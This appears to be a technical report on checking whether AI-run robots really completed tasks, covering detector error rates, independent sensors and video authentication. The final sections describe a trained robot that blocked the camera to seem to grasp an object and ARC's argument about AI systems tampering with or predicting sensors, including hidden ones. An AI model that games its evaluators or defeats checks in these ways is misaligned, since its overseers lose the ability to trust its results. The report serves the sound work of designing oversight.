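A checker can ask the same question about a recording in several wordings and return "undecided" when the answers conflict. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because rewording the question can't reveal something the recording doesn't show, for example a hidden gap between a peg and its hole.

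### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Take 1,000 attempts with a 5% failure rate, and suppose that the detector is right about 77% of the failures and 77% of the successes:

failures caught = 50 × 0.77 = about 38

false passes = 50 × 0.23 = about 12

false alarms = 950 × 0.23 = about 219

The detector flags about 257 attempts, and only 15% of them are real failures. The balance depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

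| Failure rate | Failures caught | False passes | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 115 | 115 | 77% |
| 20% | 154 | 46 | 184 | 46% |
| 5% | 38 | 12 | 219 | 15% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 228 | 3% |

A detector that judged both successful and failed attempts correctly 95.2% of the time, matching RoboJev's accuracy on its familiar robot, would do much better. If 5% of 1,000 attempts failed, it would miss about 2 failures and raise about 46 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be real.

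Anyone choosing a detector also needs its separate accuracy rates for failures and successes, because balanced accuracy averages the two. A detector strongly biased towards success might catch only 60% of failures and recognise 94% of successes. Its balanced accuracy would still be 0.77, but over 1,000 tasks with a 5% failure rate, it would raise 57 false alarms and miss 20 failures. A detector that was right 77% of the time on both failures and successes would raise 219 false alarms and miss 12 failures.

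### Better robots can leave harder failures

The table assumes that the detector catches the same share of failures at every failure rate. Guan and colleagues tested this assumption in simulation. A robot arm had to release a cube in a tray, and a fixed model, Qwen3.8-27B, used the final picture from a low camera in front to judge whether it had succeeded. In one common failure, a hover, the gripper held the cube above the tray floor and never let go.

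The team trained the robot's controller on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful, so the robot had no incentive to fool the judge. The results are averages over 20 repetitions:

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of all attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Hovers passed, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

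As the robot improved, the judge passed fewer failures overall but missed a larger share of those that remained. The tray's rim explains much of this. When the gripper holds the cube above the rim, the gap is obvious, but when the cube is lower, the rim can hide the gap from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training had removed more of the high hovers than the low ones.

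Part of the effect comes from the simple controller. Refitting it to all attempts, good and bad, raised the share of hovers passed to 41.4% without making the robot any better. The main result also covers only one task, one judge and one camera position. Still, the result is a reason to retest a detector whenever the robot improves, using the failures the robot still makes. If the catch rate in the 5% example fell from 77% to 50%, false passes would rise from 12 to 25.

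### When such a judge is useful

A detector with 77% accuracy can still reduce the work of reviewing recordings. In the 5% example, a person who watches the 257 flagged attempts finds about 38 of the 50 failures, compared with about 13 in 257 attempts chosen at random. The attempts that the detector passes have a failure rate of about 1.5%, compared with 5% overall. That rate may be acceptable for sorting training data, but probably not for releasing medical samples.

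Automatic retries are worthwhile when failures are common and a needless retry does no harm. Pacaud and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks, including stacking cups, and allowed up to three retries. In half the attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot worked.

| Detector that triggers retries | Successes in 60 normal attempts | Successes in 60 disturbed attempts |
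|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Base model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The base model helped when people disturbed the robot but seemed to worsen the robot's performance when they didn't. The team attributes this to the model's poor ability to tell successes from failures. In a laboratory, a false alarm could do more harm than wasting an attempt, because a robot that adds the same reagent twice ruins a good sample. An alarm there should make the robot pause for an inspection rather than repeat the step.

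Detectors are less useful for estimating how often a robot fails. If the error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct the count of alarms:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With 25.7% of attempts flagged, a false-alarm rate of 23% and a catch rate of 77%, this gives the correct failure rate of 5%. But if the detector's test results lead the operator to think the false-alarm rate is 21%, the estimate rises by more than half, to 8.4%.

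Local testing needs about 70 labelled failures to measure a catch rate near 77% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. A robot that fails 5% of the time would take about 1,400 attempts to produce that many. Staging failures is quicker, but the staged failures should include near misses, such as a plate resting on the rim of its slot, because testing only on obvious drops would overstate the detector's catch rate.

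## What cameras miss and other sensors can measure

A better model can correct some of a success detector's mistakes on clear recordings. But if two physical states produce the same image, no analysis of that image can tell them apart.

Suppose some connectors only touch their sockets but look exactly like fully seated ones. A judge that flags a share q of the images has no basis for choosing the bad ones, so on average it flags the same share of good and bad connectors:

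balanced accuracy = (q + (1 − q)) ÷ 2 = 0.50

That is the score for guessing, whatever the value of q.

Real images are seldom identical to the last pixel. In the plate example, a connector that stops 1 mm short would look different by about one pixel, so a closer camera might reveal the gap. Small differences of this kind help explain why no detector in FailBench scored above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly. In other cases, more pixels don't help:

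- A screw at half the specified torque can sit as flush as a correct one.
- A colourless solution can look the same at twice the intended concentration.
- A void inside a printed part disappears under the next layer of plastic. Yu, Malawade and Al Faruque (2021), in *Multi-Modal Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing*, cite a test in which a void less than 1 mm across cut a specimen's yield load, the load at which it starts to deform permanently, by 14%.
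- A machine with one wrong setting can look normal until somebody measures what it makes.

Earlier frames can sometimes help distinguish states that look alike now, because those states may have arisen differently. A camera above a 3D printer might show a void in a part before plastic covers it. Video can also show which bottle a robot drew from, but identifying the liquid then depends on the bottle's label.

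An action can also show which state an object is in. If the robot pulls gently on a latching connector, a latched one stays in place and a loose one comes out, and an external camera can record the difference.

### Resetting a grinding machine

Jonasson and Rask tested how much of a machine's setup a camera can capture. Their June 2026 master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Video as Observational Data for Machine Resetting*, concerns a machine that grinds bearing rings at the manufacturer SKF. Operators must reset the machine for each new type of ring by changing parts and settings, then grinding test rings.

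The students filmed resets with a wide-angle depth camera and a close-up action camera. In one short segment, software tracked the operator between the machine, a workstation and the control panel, and timed each visit. Such a recording can show that somebody went to the panel, but it can't reliably show what they changed.

The machine's manufacturer told the students that it had never managed to film the control screen properly, so it duplicates the screen with remote-display software instead. The students did the same and also collected about 60 internal values from the controller. The duplicated screen and the collected values supply what the video misses, but both show what the controller has stored. An independent check of a setting would have to measure its effect, for example on the size of the finished ring.

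The video and the machine data did not capture some of what the operators knew. One operator described stopping the machine because the grinding sounded wrong, and said, "you cannot get that from any graph." Operators also inspect parts for damage as they remove them. The manufacturer had tried putting a camera inside the machine, but coolant obscured the view.

The thesis also shows that a model can overlook an object that is in the picture. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small vision-language model, processed 513 frames of an operator dismantling the machine. It missed a hex key in 207 of the 309 frames that showed it, and never reported the magnetic drivehead, which was visible in 290 frames. A better model could correct those errors, but it could not recover a setting that the picture doesn't show.

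The study covers one machine in SKF's laboratory and two interviews. Jonasson and Rask did not analyse the video and machine data together, so they did not measure how much the combination would improve a check.

### Sound

A microphone can record a robot's motors and gears without being connected to the robot. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) placed one 30 to 100 cm from a small desktop arm. Their software cuts the recording into one-second pieces and calculates features such as loudness and how the energy is spread across pitches. A classifier trained on labelled recordings chooses the most likely of seven movements, each along one, two or all three axes. A checker can compare that movement with the command.

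The team tried four types of classifier:

| Test | Accuracy, worst to best classifier |
|---|---|
| Seven movements, baseline | 80–85% |
| Microphone at 30 cm | 81–88% |
| Microphone at 50 cm | 85–92% |
| Microphone at 100 cm | 80–87% |
| Speeds from 25 to 100 mm/s | 70–86% |
| Four whole tasks, such as packing | 74–86% |
| Baseline with quiet sounds reduced | 79–85% |
| Baseline with sounds above 1 kHz reduced | 75–79% |

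These figures are too low for a check that raises an alarm at any mismatched movement. If a correct job has ten movements and the classifier is right about each one 85% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so about four out of five correct jobs would raise an alarm.

In the baseline test, the classifiers recognised at least 95% of movements along a single horizontal axis, but only 54–74% of those that combined one horizontal axis with the vertical. A plate transfer needs lifting and lowering, so it would probably be among the harder jobs to recognise. The classifiers also recognised pick-and-place less often than any other task, in 52–81% of cases.

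The microphone is outside the equipment, but the classifier needs trusted recordings of each movement. It must also choose one of the seven movements, so it mislabels any other movement as one of them. Filtering out background noise did not improve the results overall, perhaps because it also removed useful sound.

Erdogan and colleagues did not test worn gears, real faults or a second robot. Wear could change the sound of a correct movement and cause false alarms. Making new reference recordings would stop the alarms but could also train the classifier to accept a developing fault, much as recalibrating a camera from a faulty arm hides the fault. An arm with an empty gripper may also sound almost the same as one carrying a light plate.

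### Motor current

The current that drives a motor is more direct evidence of movement than the controller log, and a clamp around the wire can measure it without interrupting the circuit. *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (Moore, Gatlin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this idea on a desktop 3D printer with four motors. Three of them position the nozzle and the print, and the fourth feeds the plastic.

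The method compares each print with earlier prints of the same object:

1. Print the object several times and inspect the results, if necessary by breaking them.
2. Record the current in each motor during these good prints.
3. Calculate how much the recordings normally differ from one another at each moment.
4. Record a new print and compare it with a good one.
5. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds the normal variation by a set margin, here 0.1 amperes above its highest peak.

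The team made at least ten good recordings per motor of a small cube. They then added, deleted or reordered individual movement commands and made at least three recordings per motor of each altered version. The current in both horizontal motors revealed all three kinds of change, with no false alarms.

The fourth change swapped a command that moved the nozzle while feeding plastic for one that only moved the nozzle. This left a void that a camera can't find in the finished part. The horizontal motors behaved normally, and the feed motor paused for only a fraction of a cycle. People could see the pause in the recording, but the automatic threshold missed it because the feed motor's current varied so much between good prints.

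Even the successful detections depended mostly on timing. An extra command delayed everything after it, so the new recording no longer lined up with the good one and the difference between them rose from below 0.5 amperes to nearly 2. A harmless delay could have a similar effect. *Trustworthy Cyber Physical Additive Manufacturing with Untrusted Controllers* calls such variation in timing "time noise" and reports finding no earlier detector that accounted for it.

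The probes and the computer that analysed their readings were separate from the printer, but the printer's fan control triggered the recording. A separate trigger would remove this dependence on the printer.

Motor current is also a more reliable record of what the controller commanded than of what the machine did. If a belt slips or the nozzle clogs, the current may look normal while the print is wrong. Moore and colleagues limited the method to printers whose motors receive no position feedback. Most robot arms use feedback, so their current changes with load and friction as well as with the command. A checker would also need the feedback signals, which normally come from the controller.

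### Combined sensing of printers

Comparing every print with earlier good ones is impractical when each object is different. Yu and colleagues instead used recordings from a trusted printer to train a model that infers a printer's movements from its physical emissions. A second program compares the inferred movements with the print instructions. The trusted recordings have to cover the relevant movements and speeds, but they don't have to come from printing the same object.

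The team fitted an Ultimaker 3 printer with four microphones, three vibration sensors, three magnetic sensors and one current sensor. The combined system was better than any single type of sensor at identifying which axis was moving, but sound alone and vibration alone each came within 5% of its accuracy. One cheap sensor type might therefore provide most of the benefit.

The overall detection accuracy was 98.15%. For that test, the researchers kept the sensor recordings of normal prints and altered the instructions so the two no longer matched. This makes it easy to produce many examples, but it doesn't reproduce everything that happens in a real faulty print. They also printed an altered gear and an altered wrench, and the system detected both. Those changes were visible, but similar ones could be hidden inside a part.

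The system identified the moving axis correctly in 99.17% of the rows of data, but the remaining errors, about eight in every thousand rows, can still produce many false alarms. A checker should therefore look for groups of mismatches instead of reacting to each one.

Because the method assumes that the instructions sent to the printer are correct, it can detect when the printer deviates from them, but not when somebody has altered the design beforehand. *A Physical Hash for Preventing and Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* proposes linking the part to its intended design with a QR code that the printer makes alongside it. The code contains a digital fingerprint of the intended settings and nozzle path. A measuring system with no connection to the printer or the network then checks the part.

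Later work on power monitoring includes *Monitoring Energy Consumption for Cyberattack Detection in Additive Manufacturing Systems*, which describes a model that predicts the energy each command should use. Unusually large prediction errors suggest tampering. In *WattShield*, Ahsan and Ahmed (2025) use power monitoring to look for malicious versions of a printer's firmware, its built-in software. The 2025 Virginia Tech thesis *Enhancing Power Side-Channel Detection of Attacks to Additive Manufacturing Systems* addresses sabotage that includes internal voids, the kind of defect the 2017 threshold missed.

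### Force and torque

Force is more direct evidence of contact than sound or current, but it doesn't show what the robot touched. In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra used a robot to insert 15 types of connector, relying on cameras, force readings and touch sensors in the gripper. An insertion counted only if the connector reached its mechanical stop; looking seated on camera was not enough. The robot succeeded in 136 of 150 attempts, with success rates ranging from 100% for easy connectors to 78% for tight or very small ones.

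A rising force can mean that the plug has reached its stop, jammed, or hit the edge of the socket. Shan and colleagues therefore instruct the agent to interpret the force together with the images. In simulation, the agent inserted a peg in eight of ten attempts with force readings and in seven of ten when the readings were hidden from it. Seven of the eight successes with force readings came while the agent was still correcting its alignment, whereas all seven without them came from a forced final push.

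*Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) counts an insertion as successful at 80% of full depth, so some of its successes would fail a test that requires the connector to reach its stop. *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion* (2025) points out that cameras are often no help with flat cables because circuit components block their view.

Parts that snap together produce a brief jolt. Kumar, S and colleagues (2025), in *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies*, recorded about 500 insertions with several sensors at once and trained the same type of model on each signal. The F1 score combines the share of snaps detected with the share of detections that were real, and a perfect score is 1.

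| Signal | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's joints | 0.88 |
| Force along the direction of insertion | 0.87 |
| Effort of the robot's joints | 0.86 |
| Vibration of the gripper | 0.81 |
| Contact microphone | 0.72 |
| Pressure pads in the fingers | 0.69 |
| Sideways force | 0.62 |

The best signal came from the robot itself, so using it would add little independence. The force sensor that the team added to the gripper did almost as well. A similar sensor under the socket, with its own recorder, could measure the push from outside the robot. These scores come from short recordings that people had aligned with each snap. The same models performed inconsistently on continuous data, and that result matters more for a working checker.

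*Towards High Precision* (Duan, Hagelskjær and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine a quick force check with a slower inspection of the finished part. A robot inserted a component of an injection device into a fixture, sometimes the wrong way round. Software compared the two-second force curve with the 11 most similar earlier curves. If all 11 had the same outcome, the software accepted it. Otherwise, the system measured the part's height, which took five seconds and showed which way round it was.

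With this rule, 97.7% of the insertions that the software passed were correct, compared with 83.6% when it had to decide every case by majority vote. The average number of false passes fell from 46.8 to 2.6, partly because the software decided fewer cases. About 402 of the 704 insertions still needed a height measurement.

Duan and colleagues note that temperature, friction and surface variations affect force readings. Their system adapts by adding newly measured parts to its reference set, so it needs no separate collection of trusted runs. The height check supplies the correct answers, which keeps the software from training on its own errors. But the force sensor is built into the robot's wrist, so the height measurement is better suited to an external check.

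Tightening a screw takes torque, or turning force. *PyScrew* (West and Deuse, 2025) describes recordings of more than 34,000 screwdriving operations on plastic housings. The machine finds the hole, drives the screw in, tightens it to 1.1 newton-metres (Nm) and then aims for 1.4 Nm, with 1.2 to 1.6 Nm allowed. Software can plot torque against the angle turned and compare the curve with those from good runs. An earlier program by the same researchers was 99% accurate at detecting abnormal runs caused by repeated use of the threads.

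A screw can reach the correct final torque without the correct clamping force, because some of the torque goes into overcoming friction. Dirt, wear and surface treatments change the torque curve, so the reference runs should include normal variation in materials. The torque sensor is part of the screwdriving station, so for an outside check, somebody could test a sample of finished screws with a separately calibrated torque wrench.

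### Weight and concentration

A balance under a sample plate can detect missing liquid without a view into the wells. If a robot puts 0.2 ml of water in each of 96 wells, the liquid weighs about 19.2 g. Skipping a column of eight wells lowers the total by 1.6 g, and skipping a single well lowers it by 0.2 g. A balance accurate to 0.01 g could detect either error if someone weighed the empty plate first.

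A balance is independent of the robot if it has its own power supply and recorder. It needs a known test weight and an expected value, but no recording of a correct run. Air currents and vibration disturb the reading, so the robot should pause during weighing. Evaporation lowers the weight over time, and wear or dirt can shift the balance's zero point.

Weighing a plate can also miss errors, because too much liquid in one well can cancel too little in another. Weight is a poor test of concentration, since doubling a salt solution from 0.9% to 1.8% adds only about 0.12 g to the whole plate, the same as a 0.6% error in volume.

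Concentration is easier to measure with light if the dissolved substance absorbs a suitable wavelength. A plate reader shines light through each well and measures how much gets through:

absorbance = absorption coefficient × concentration × depth of liquid

Absorbance may be measured with ultraviolet light, which an ordinary camera doesn't record. But if adding water doubles the volume in a straight-sided well, the concentration halves and the depth doubles, so the absorbance stays the same. Weighing the plate before and after filling would reveal the extra water. Together, the two measurements can confirm a claimed concentration that neither could confirm alone, as long as the substance is the expected one.

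### Matching claims to sensors

Inspecting the finished product is often cheaper than monitoring every movement, and it usually requires a specification rather than a recording of a correct run. However, it comes too late to prevent damage during the run, and tests that destroy the product can cover only a sample. Where possible, the inspection instrument should have its own power, clock and calibration, so that a single fault is less likely to affect both the instrument and the equipment it checks.

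The table gives the cheapest method likely to settle each claim. These are judgments based on typical equipment, not measured cost comparisons.

| Claim | Cheapest suitable check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The plate is in slot 3 | External camera with the slot label in view | What the wells contain |
| The robot performed roughly the right movements | External camera, or a microphone if the view is blocked and occasional errors are acceptable | Whether the task succeeded |
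| The printer's horizontal motors followed the usual sequence | Clamp-on current probes and recordings of good prints | Whether a belt slipped or plastic came out |
| A latching connector is fully seated | A gentle pull, or a depth gauge on the finished assembly | Whether the pins make electrical contact |
| A screw has the right torque | A calibrated torque wrench on a sample of finished screws | The exact clamping force |
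| The plate received the right total amount of liquid | A balance, with the plate's empty weight known | The amount in each well |
| A known light-absorbing solution has the right concentration | A plate reader, with the volume checked separately | Contaminants that absorb at other wavelengths |
| A printed part has no internal void | An X-ray scan fine enough for the smallest void that matters | Weaknesses that don't change the part's structure at that scale |
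| A grinding machine's size setting is right | A gauge on the first finished ring | Settings that don't affect the measured size |

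## False recordings and misleading scenes

A camera check can fail even when the lens, clock and software work properly. Somebody may have altered or replaced the recording, or a genuine recording may show a scene that looks like a success when the action failed. Cryptography and lighting can help show that a video is a genuine recording of a particular place at a particular time, but they can't show that a robot hand in the video is actually holding a plate.

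### Signed video and sealed cameras

In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a paper for a 2014 symposium on nuclear safeguards, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues say that authentication should establish that the video comes from the expected source, at the expected time, and that nobody has modified the images.

A digital signature helps reviewers detect altered recordings. The camera calculates a short fingerprint of each image and signs it with a secret key. A reviewer with the matching public key can check the image against the signature. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. The signed data should also include the time and a frame number, because otherwise a missing frame could go unnoticed. Some systems use one shared key for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one.

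A signature is only as trustworthy as the camera that holds the signing key, so safeguards cameras sign their images close to the sensor, inside a housing that shows if anyone has opened it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, has the most established system of this kind. Fournier (2016) reports in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* that the agency was using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras have long-lasting batteries and three layers of cryptographic protection. An inner unit protects the optical sensor and the secret keys, and detects attempts to open the unit. Software picks out movement in the images, and inspectors compare what they see with the operations the facility reported.

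This is a useful model for checking an AI-operated laboratory, because the IAEA also relies on cameras in buildings that somebody else controls. But its cameras take still pictures, at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. Long intervals are enough in a storage area, where moving the material requires a crane. The plate in the running example crosses the bench in about 0.8 seconds, so a laboratory needs continuous video. The agency also pairs its cameras with radiation detectors, because cameras can't detect radiation, and the pictures help inspectors work out why a reading changed. A balance and a camera could complement each other in the same way.

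A valid signature proves where an image came from and that it hasn't been altered, but the scene itself may still be misleading. Baldwin and colleagues point out that signing begins at the camera, so it can't detect tampering in front of the lens. They suggest placing several cameras so that each has another in view.

They also propose a live test. The inspector's equipment shines small spots of light into the scene, unpredictably varying their colour, brightness or position, and software checks that the right change appears in the right frame. A clock in the scene would be a weaker test because its owner can set it to any time. The team built a mock-up with LEDs of four colours. A blue spot was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room, but the team had not yet automated detection.

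### Mains flicker as a time mark

Supply and demand on an electricity grid never match exactly, so the mains frequency drifts slightly around 50 or 60 Hz. The drift is nearly the same across a whole connected grid at any moment. Many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, so a video can carry a trace of the drift. If somebody has kept a separate record of the grid's frequency, software can find the time at which the two match.

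A rolling shutter helps because each row is a separate sample of the light. The camera in the plate example therefore provides 32,400 brightness samples a second instead of 30. But it collects no rows between the end of one readout and the start of the next. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics*, worked out what this idle period does to the signal (ENF stands for electric network frequency). If software joins the rows together as though there were no gap, the flicker appears at

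shifted frequency = flicker frequency ± m × frame rate

where m is a whole number. A longer idle period also weakens the signal. The example camera reads out for 20 ms of every 33.3 ms, so it is idle 40% of the time. On a 50 Hz grid, its strongest trace would appear at 100 − 30 = 70 Hz, with about half as much power at 40 Hz. Software that looked only at 100 Hz could miss it.

The team tested whether the trace could confirm when a video was made. Every decision was correct for the 12 original videos of a plain wall. On 48 compressed versions, the best method was right for 34, wrong for one and undecided for 13. On 24 videos of moving scenes, it was right for 20, wrong for two and undecided for two.

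Flicker alone does not show whether a recording is real. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *Frame Rate, Not the Grid*, measured its strength in 804 real and AI-generated clips. A real clip had stronger flicker than a generated one only 50.9% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Reading the nominal mains frequency from a short clip is also unreliable. Automatic exposure and video compression can cause small changes in brightness from frame to frame, which produce false signals at every multiple of the frame rate. A clip at 30 frames per second can therefore have a false signal at 120 Hz, the rate at which lights flicker on 60 Hz mains, and appear to come from a 60 Hz country wherever it was made. In a set of 346 clips at common frame rates, the frame rate determined the reading every time. Synthetic clips with a real mains signal mostly gave the right answer, so the false readings seem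 to arise when there is no such signal. Recording at a rate such as 27 frames per second keeps the false signals from overlapping with the mains flicker.

A match with an independent record of the grid's frequency is much better evidence. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) describes software that looks for this match in a recording's pictures and in its sound, which can contain mains hum. Given a 24-hour record of the grid, the software found the time of a sound recording to within about one second.

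That result applies only to recordings with a usable trace. An improved method raised the share of such recordings from 10% to 38%. The software separated true recording times from false ones perfectly for these recordings, but its score fell to 0.774 over all 40 test recordings (guessing would score 0.5). A separate detector, which checks whether the mains signal looks natural, accepted 93% of genuine sound recordings and 100% of genuine videos, though the videos came from a collection of only 11.

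There is less evidence that pictures can be matched to the grid record. In one real scene, the flicker matched the record and correlated with the hum in the soundtrack at 0.80. Two AI recreations of the scene showed 60 Hz, although the real place had a 50 Hz supply. The recreations' frame rates may be the only reason for this difference, given what the same researchers found about short clips.

In a robot cell, the method can support a claim about when a long recording was made, but it can't time a single placement. Vatansever and colleagues estimated the frequency from 20 seconds of video at a time, about 25 times as long as the plate's move. The method also needs lamps that flicker, so it wouldn't work under the steady lighting that prevents dark bands in the picture. The mains signal isn't secret either, and Wyton and Rehman don't claim the method works against an adversary who has a genuine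 trace from the right grid and time. They also note that the signal authenticates the capture, not the content.

Public grid records exist for the United Kingdom and continental Europe, but not everywhere. A laboratory can instead record its own mains supply on a device that the robot's operator can't change.

### Coded room lighting

The owner of a room can also add a deliberate signal to the room's lighting. However, people easily notice slow flicker, and an ordinary camera can't follow fast flicker without special processing.

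*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a lamp that combines ten types of coloured LED into two mixtures, which look like the same white light to people but slightly different to cameras. Switching between the mixtures sends 15 bits per second, enough for 128 bits in a ten-second clip. Cameras running at 30 to 60 frames per second can record the signal.

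Two phones and a conventional camera each received 6,400 bits without an error. Tests with ten scenes, and with various distances and viewing angles, also produced no errors. Fifteen people reported flicker in 9.3% of trials with the coded light, compared with 98.7% when the lamp's brightness changed by 3% instead.

A 128-bit code could hold the place and time, or a random number chosen just before the job. Finding that number in the video would be evidence that the recording wasn't made earlier. But the tests mostly used still objects, with the lamp less than a metre away. Moving shadows, shiny surfaces, changes in room light and automatic exposure can disturb the signal. The software also averages the signal over the whole picture, so a correct code doesn't show that every part of the picture is genuine.

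Cornell University's noise-coded illumination can check separate parts of a picture. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, vary a lamp's brightness in a secret pattern that resembles random noise. The pattern uses frequencies between 2 and 9 Hz, slow enough for ordinary video but fast enough to avoid triggering automatic exposure. If L is the lamp's average brightness, c(t) is the code at time t, and r is how strongly one spot in the scene reflects the lamp's light to the camera, that spot's brightness is

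y(t) = r × (L + c(t)) + noise

Software that has the code can recover r:

r ≈ sum of c(t) × y(t) ÷ sum of c(t)²

Suppose the code over four frames is +1, −1, −1, +1 and a pixel measures 102, 98, 98, 102. The formula gives (102 − 98 − 98 + 102) ÷ 4 = 2. A pasted-in patch with a constant brightness of 100 would give 0. Applying the formula to every pixel produces a code image, which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were lighting it. Inserted objects usually appear black in this image.

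The code also works as a timeline. In a staged interview, the team used it to show that the answers in an edited video were recorded before the questions. They demonstrated the method in nine real scenes, including an event where more than 100 people did not notice the coding. Both a modified lamp costing less than $50 and computer screens could produce the coded light.

Most of the experiments analysed 15 seconds of video at a time, or 450 frames at 30 frames per second. The software can reduce the effect of movement, but constant motion is still a problem, so the method suits a plate resting in its slot better than one crossing the bench. Results are inconclusive where the coded light doesn't reach or the picture is overexposed. Heavy compression damages the code image sooner than the timeline. In sunlight, the normal way of matching the video to the code failed, although the team recovered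 the match from shaded areas. Edits that change only a surface's colour or brightness are especially hard to detect, which matters if the evidence is a coloured label or solution.

The check depends on trusting whoever controls the lamp and its codes. If an AI agent runs the laboratory's lighting as well as its robot, the coded light should be on a separate system that the agent cannot control.

| Problem | Signed video | Mains-frequency match | Coded lighting |
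|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the images after recording | Detects it | May detect cuts, but not changes to objects | Noise-coded light often detects it in still, well-lit areas |
| Somebody presents an old recording as new | Detects it if the signed time is reliable | Detects it if the trace is usable | Detects it if the code doesn't repeat |
| The real scene gives a false impression | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |

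### The robot that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which genuine footage misled people. The researchers were training AI systems from human judgements instead of a written definition of success. A person watched two short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A model learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to do what the model scored highly. This worked well for some tasks. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

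A robot being trained to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the video clips approved, and training reinforced the behaviour without the robot needing any concept of deception.

The cause was that a single camera's view doesn't show depth directly. In the plate example, a hand 100 mm nearer to the camera than the plate would look only about 7% larger than it would beside the plate (1,500 mm ÷ 1,400 mm ≈ 1.07).

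The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They report that this addressed the problem, but give no figures for how often it had occurred. The lines removed one ambiguity, but the training method still rewarded whatever looked right. For a real robot, a second camera at the side or a test lift would be a stronger check on the grasp.

### The general argument

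*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), addresses a general version of this problem. Its example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In the version given in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an AI model predicts very accurately what the cameras will see. The task is to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault, or only that it will appear to stay because someone has tampered with the cameras or swapped in a fake.

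The argument that sensors alone can't solve this has four premises:

1. People judge the result from a fixed set of sensors.
2. Some bad outcomes produce the same readings as a good outcome.
3. The AI system has actions available that lead to some of those outcomes.
4. Training or planning selects actions because they produce good readings.

If all four are true, nothing in the selection process favors a real success over a failure with identical readings. A long enough search can find such failures, particularly if they are easier to reach than success.

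The second premise is hard to deny, since a loose screw and a tight one can look identical. Whether the third holds depends on the equipment. A fixed arm that moves plates has far fewer ways to produce a false appearance than a system that can rearrange a whole laboratory. Whether the fourth holds depends on how hard the task is and how people train and use the system.

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 possible plans for an easy task. Of these, 1,000 would succeed and 50 would fail but look successful. If the planner picks at random from the 1,050 that look successful, it picks a failure about 5% of the time. If the task is so hard that only 10 plans would succeed, but the same 50 failures look successful, it picks a failure about 83% of the time, even with the same cameras and the same way of choosing.

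"Latent knowledge" is information inside the model that the predicted pictures don't show. The model might represent that the diamond is gone while predicting that it will appear on camera. One could train the model to answer questions about the diamond, using answers supplied by people. But whenever those answers are correct, a model that reports what a person would conclude from the cameras would score just as well as one that reports the truth. The first model would repeat people's mistakes when the cameras mislead them.

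### Held-out sensors

An obvious response is to add a sensor that the AI system has no information about. People train or select the system using one set of cameras, then check the results with another. A plan that looks good in footage from the first set won't necessarily look good in footage from the second. If the hidden sensor is otherwise reliable, it should catch many of the failures the search found.

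People have to use a hidden sensor sparingly. If they retrain the system every time the sensor reveals a problem, they start selecting for systems that pass that sensor's checks too. Machine learning researchers keep a final test set out of development for the same reason.

ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a version in which people see readings from an extra sensor before they answer questions about the outcome, but the model never has to predict those readings. The model can still learn about the sensor from people's answers. It might also detect the sensor, or infer its likely position from where people put sensors in the past. It could then predict what a person would conclude from all the sensors together. Predicting the readings of several sensors need not be much harder than predicting those of one, and the model doesn't have to be certain which sensors exist.

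Placing sensors at random doesn't fully prevent false recordings. One proposal is to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then use it to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody has built. But all the training examples come from real sensors, so a model that can tell which sensors exist may give meaningless answers about the others. Even a correct prediction could be a false reading if the AI system would have found and altered the sensor had it been built.

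Later experiments can also mislead, because the instruments that record them may be compromised or an AI system could design an experiment that creates misleading evidence. Measuring how easily people can uncover a problem is an unreliable test of safety, since the most thoroughly altered scene could take the longest to expose and so look the safest. In the most extreme case, ARC imagines tiny machines that replace everything in the room and imitate the result of almost any test.

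ARC claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The tiny machines matter to someone who wants a guarantee against any future system, but they aren't a reason to leave a second camera out of a laboratory today. The leak through people's answers is a more practical concern, and an operator can reduce it by keeping the hidden sensor's results out of training, planning and retries. A capable agent could still guess that the sensor exists, but a hidden sensor that measures a different physical property, such as weight, would still catch many plans that only look right.

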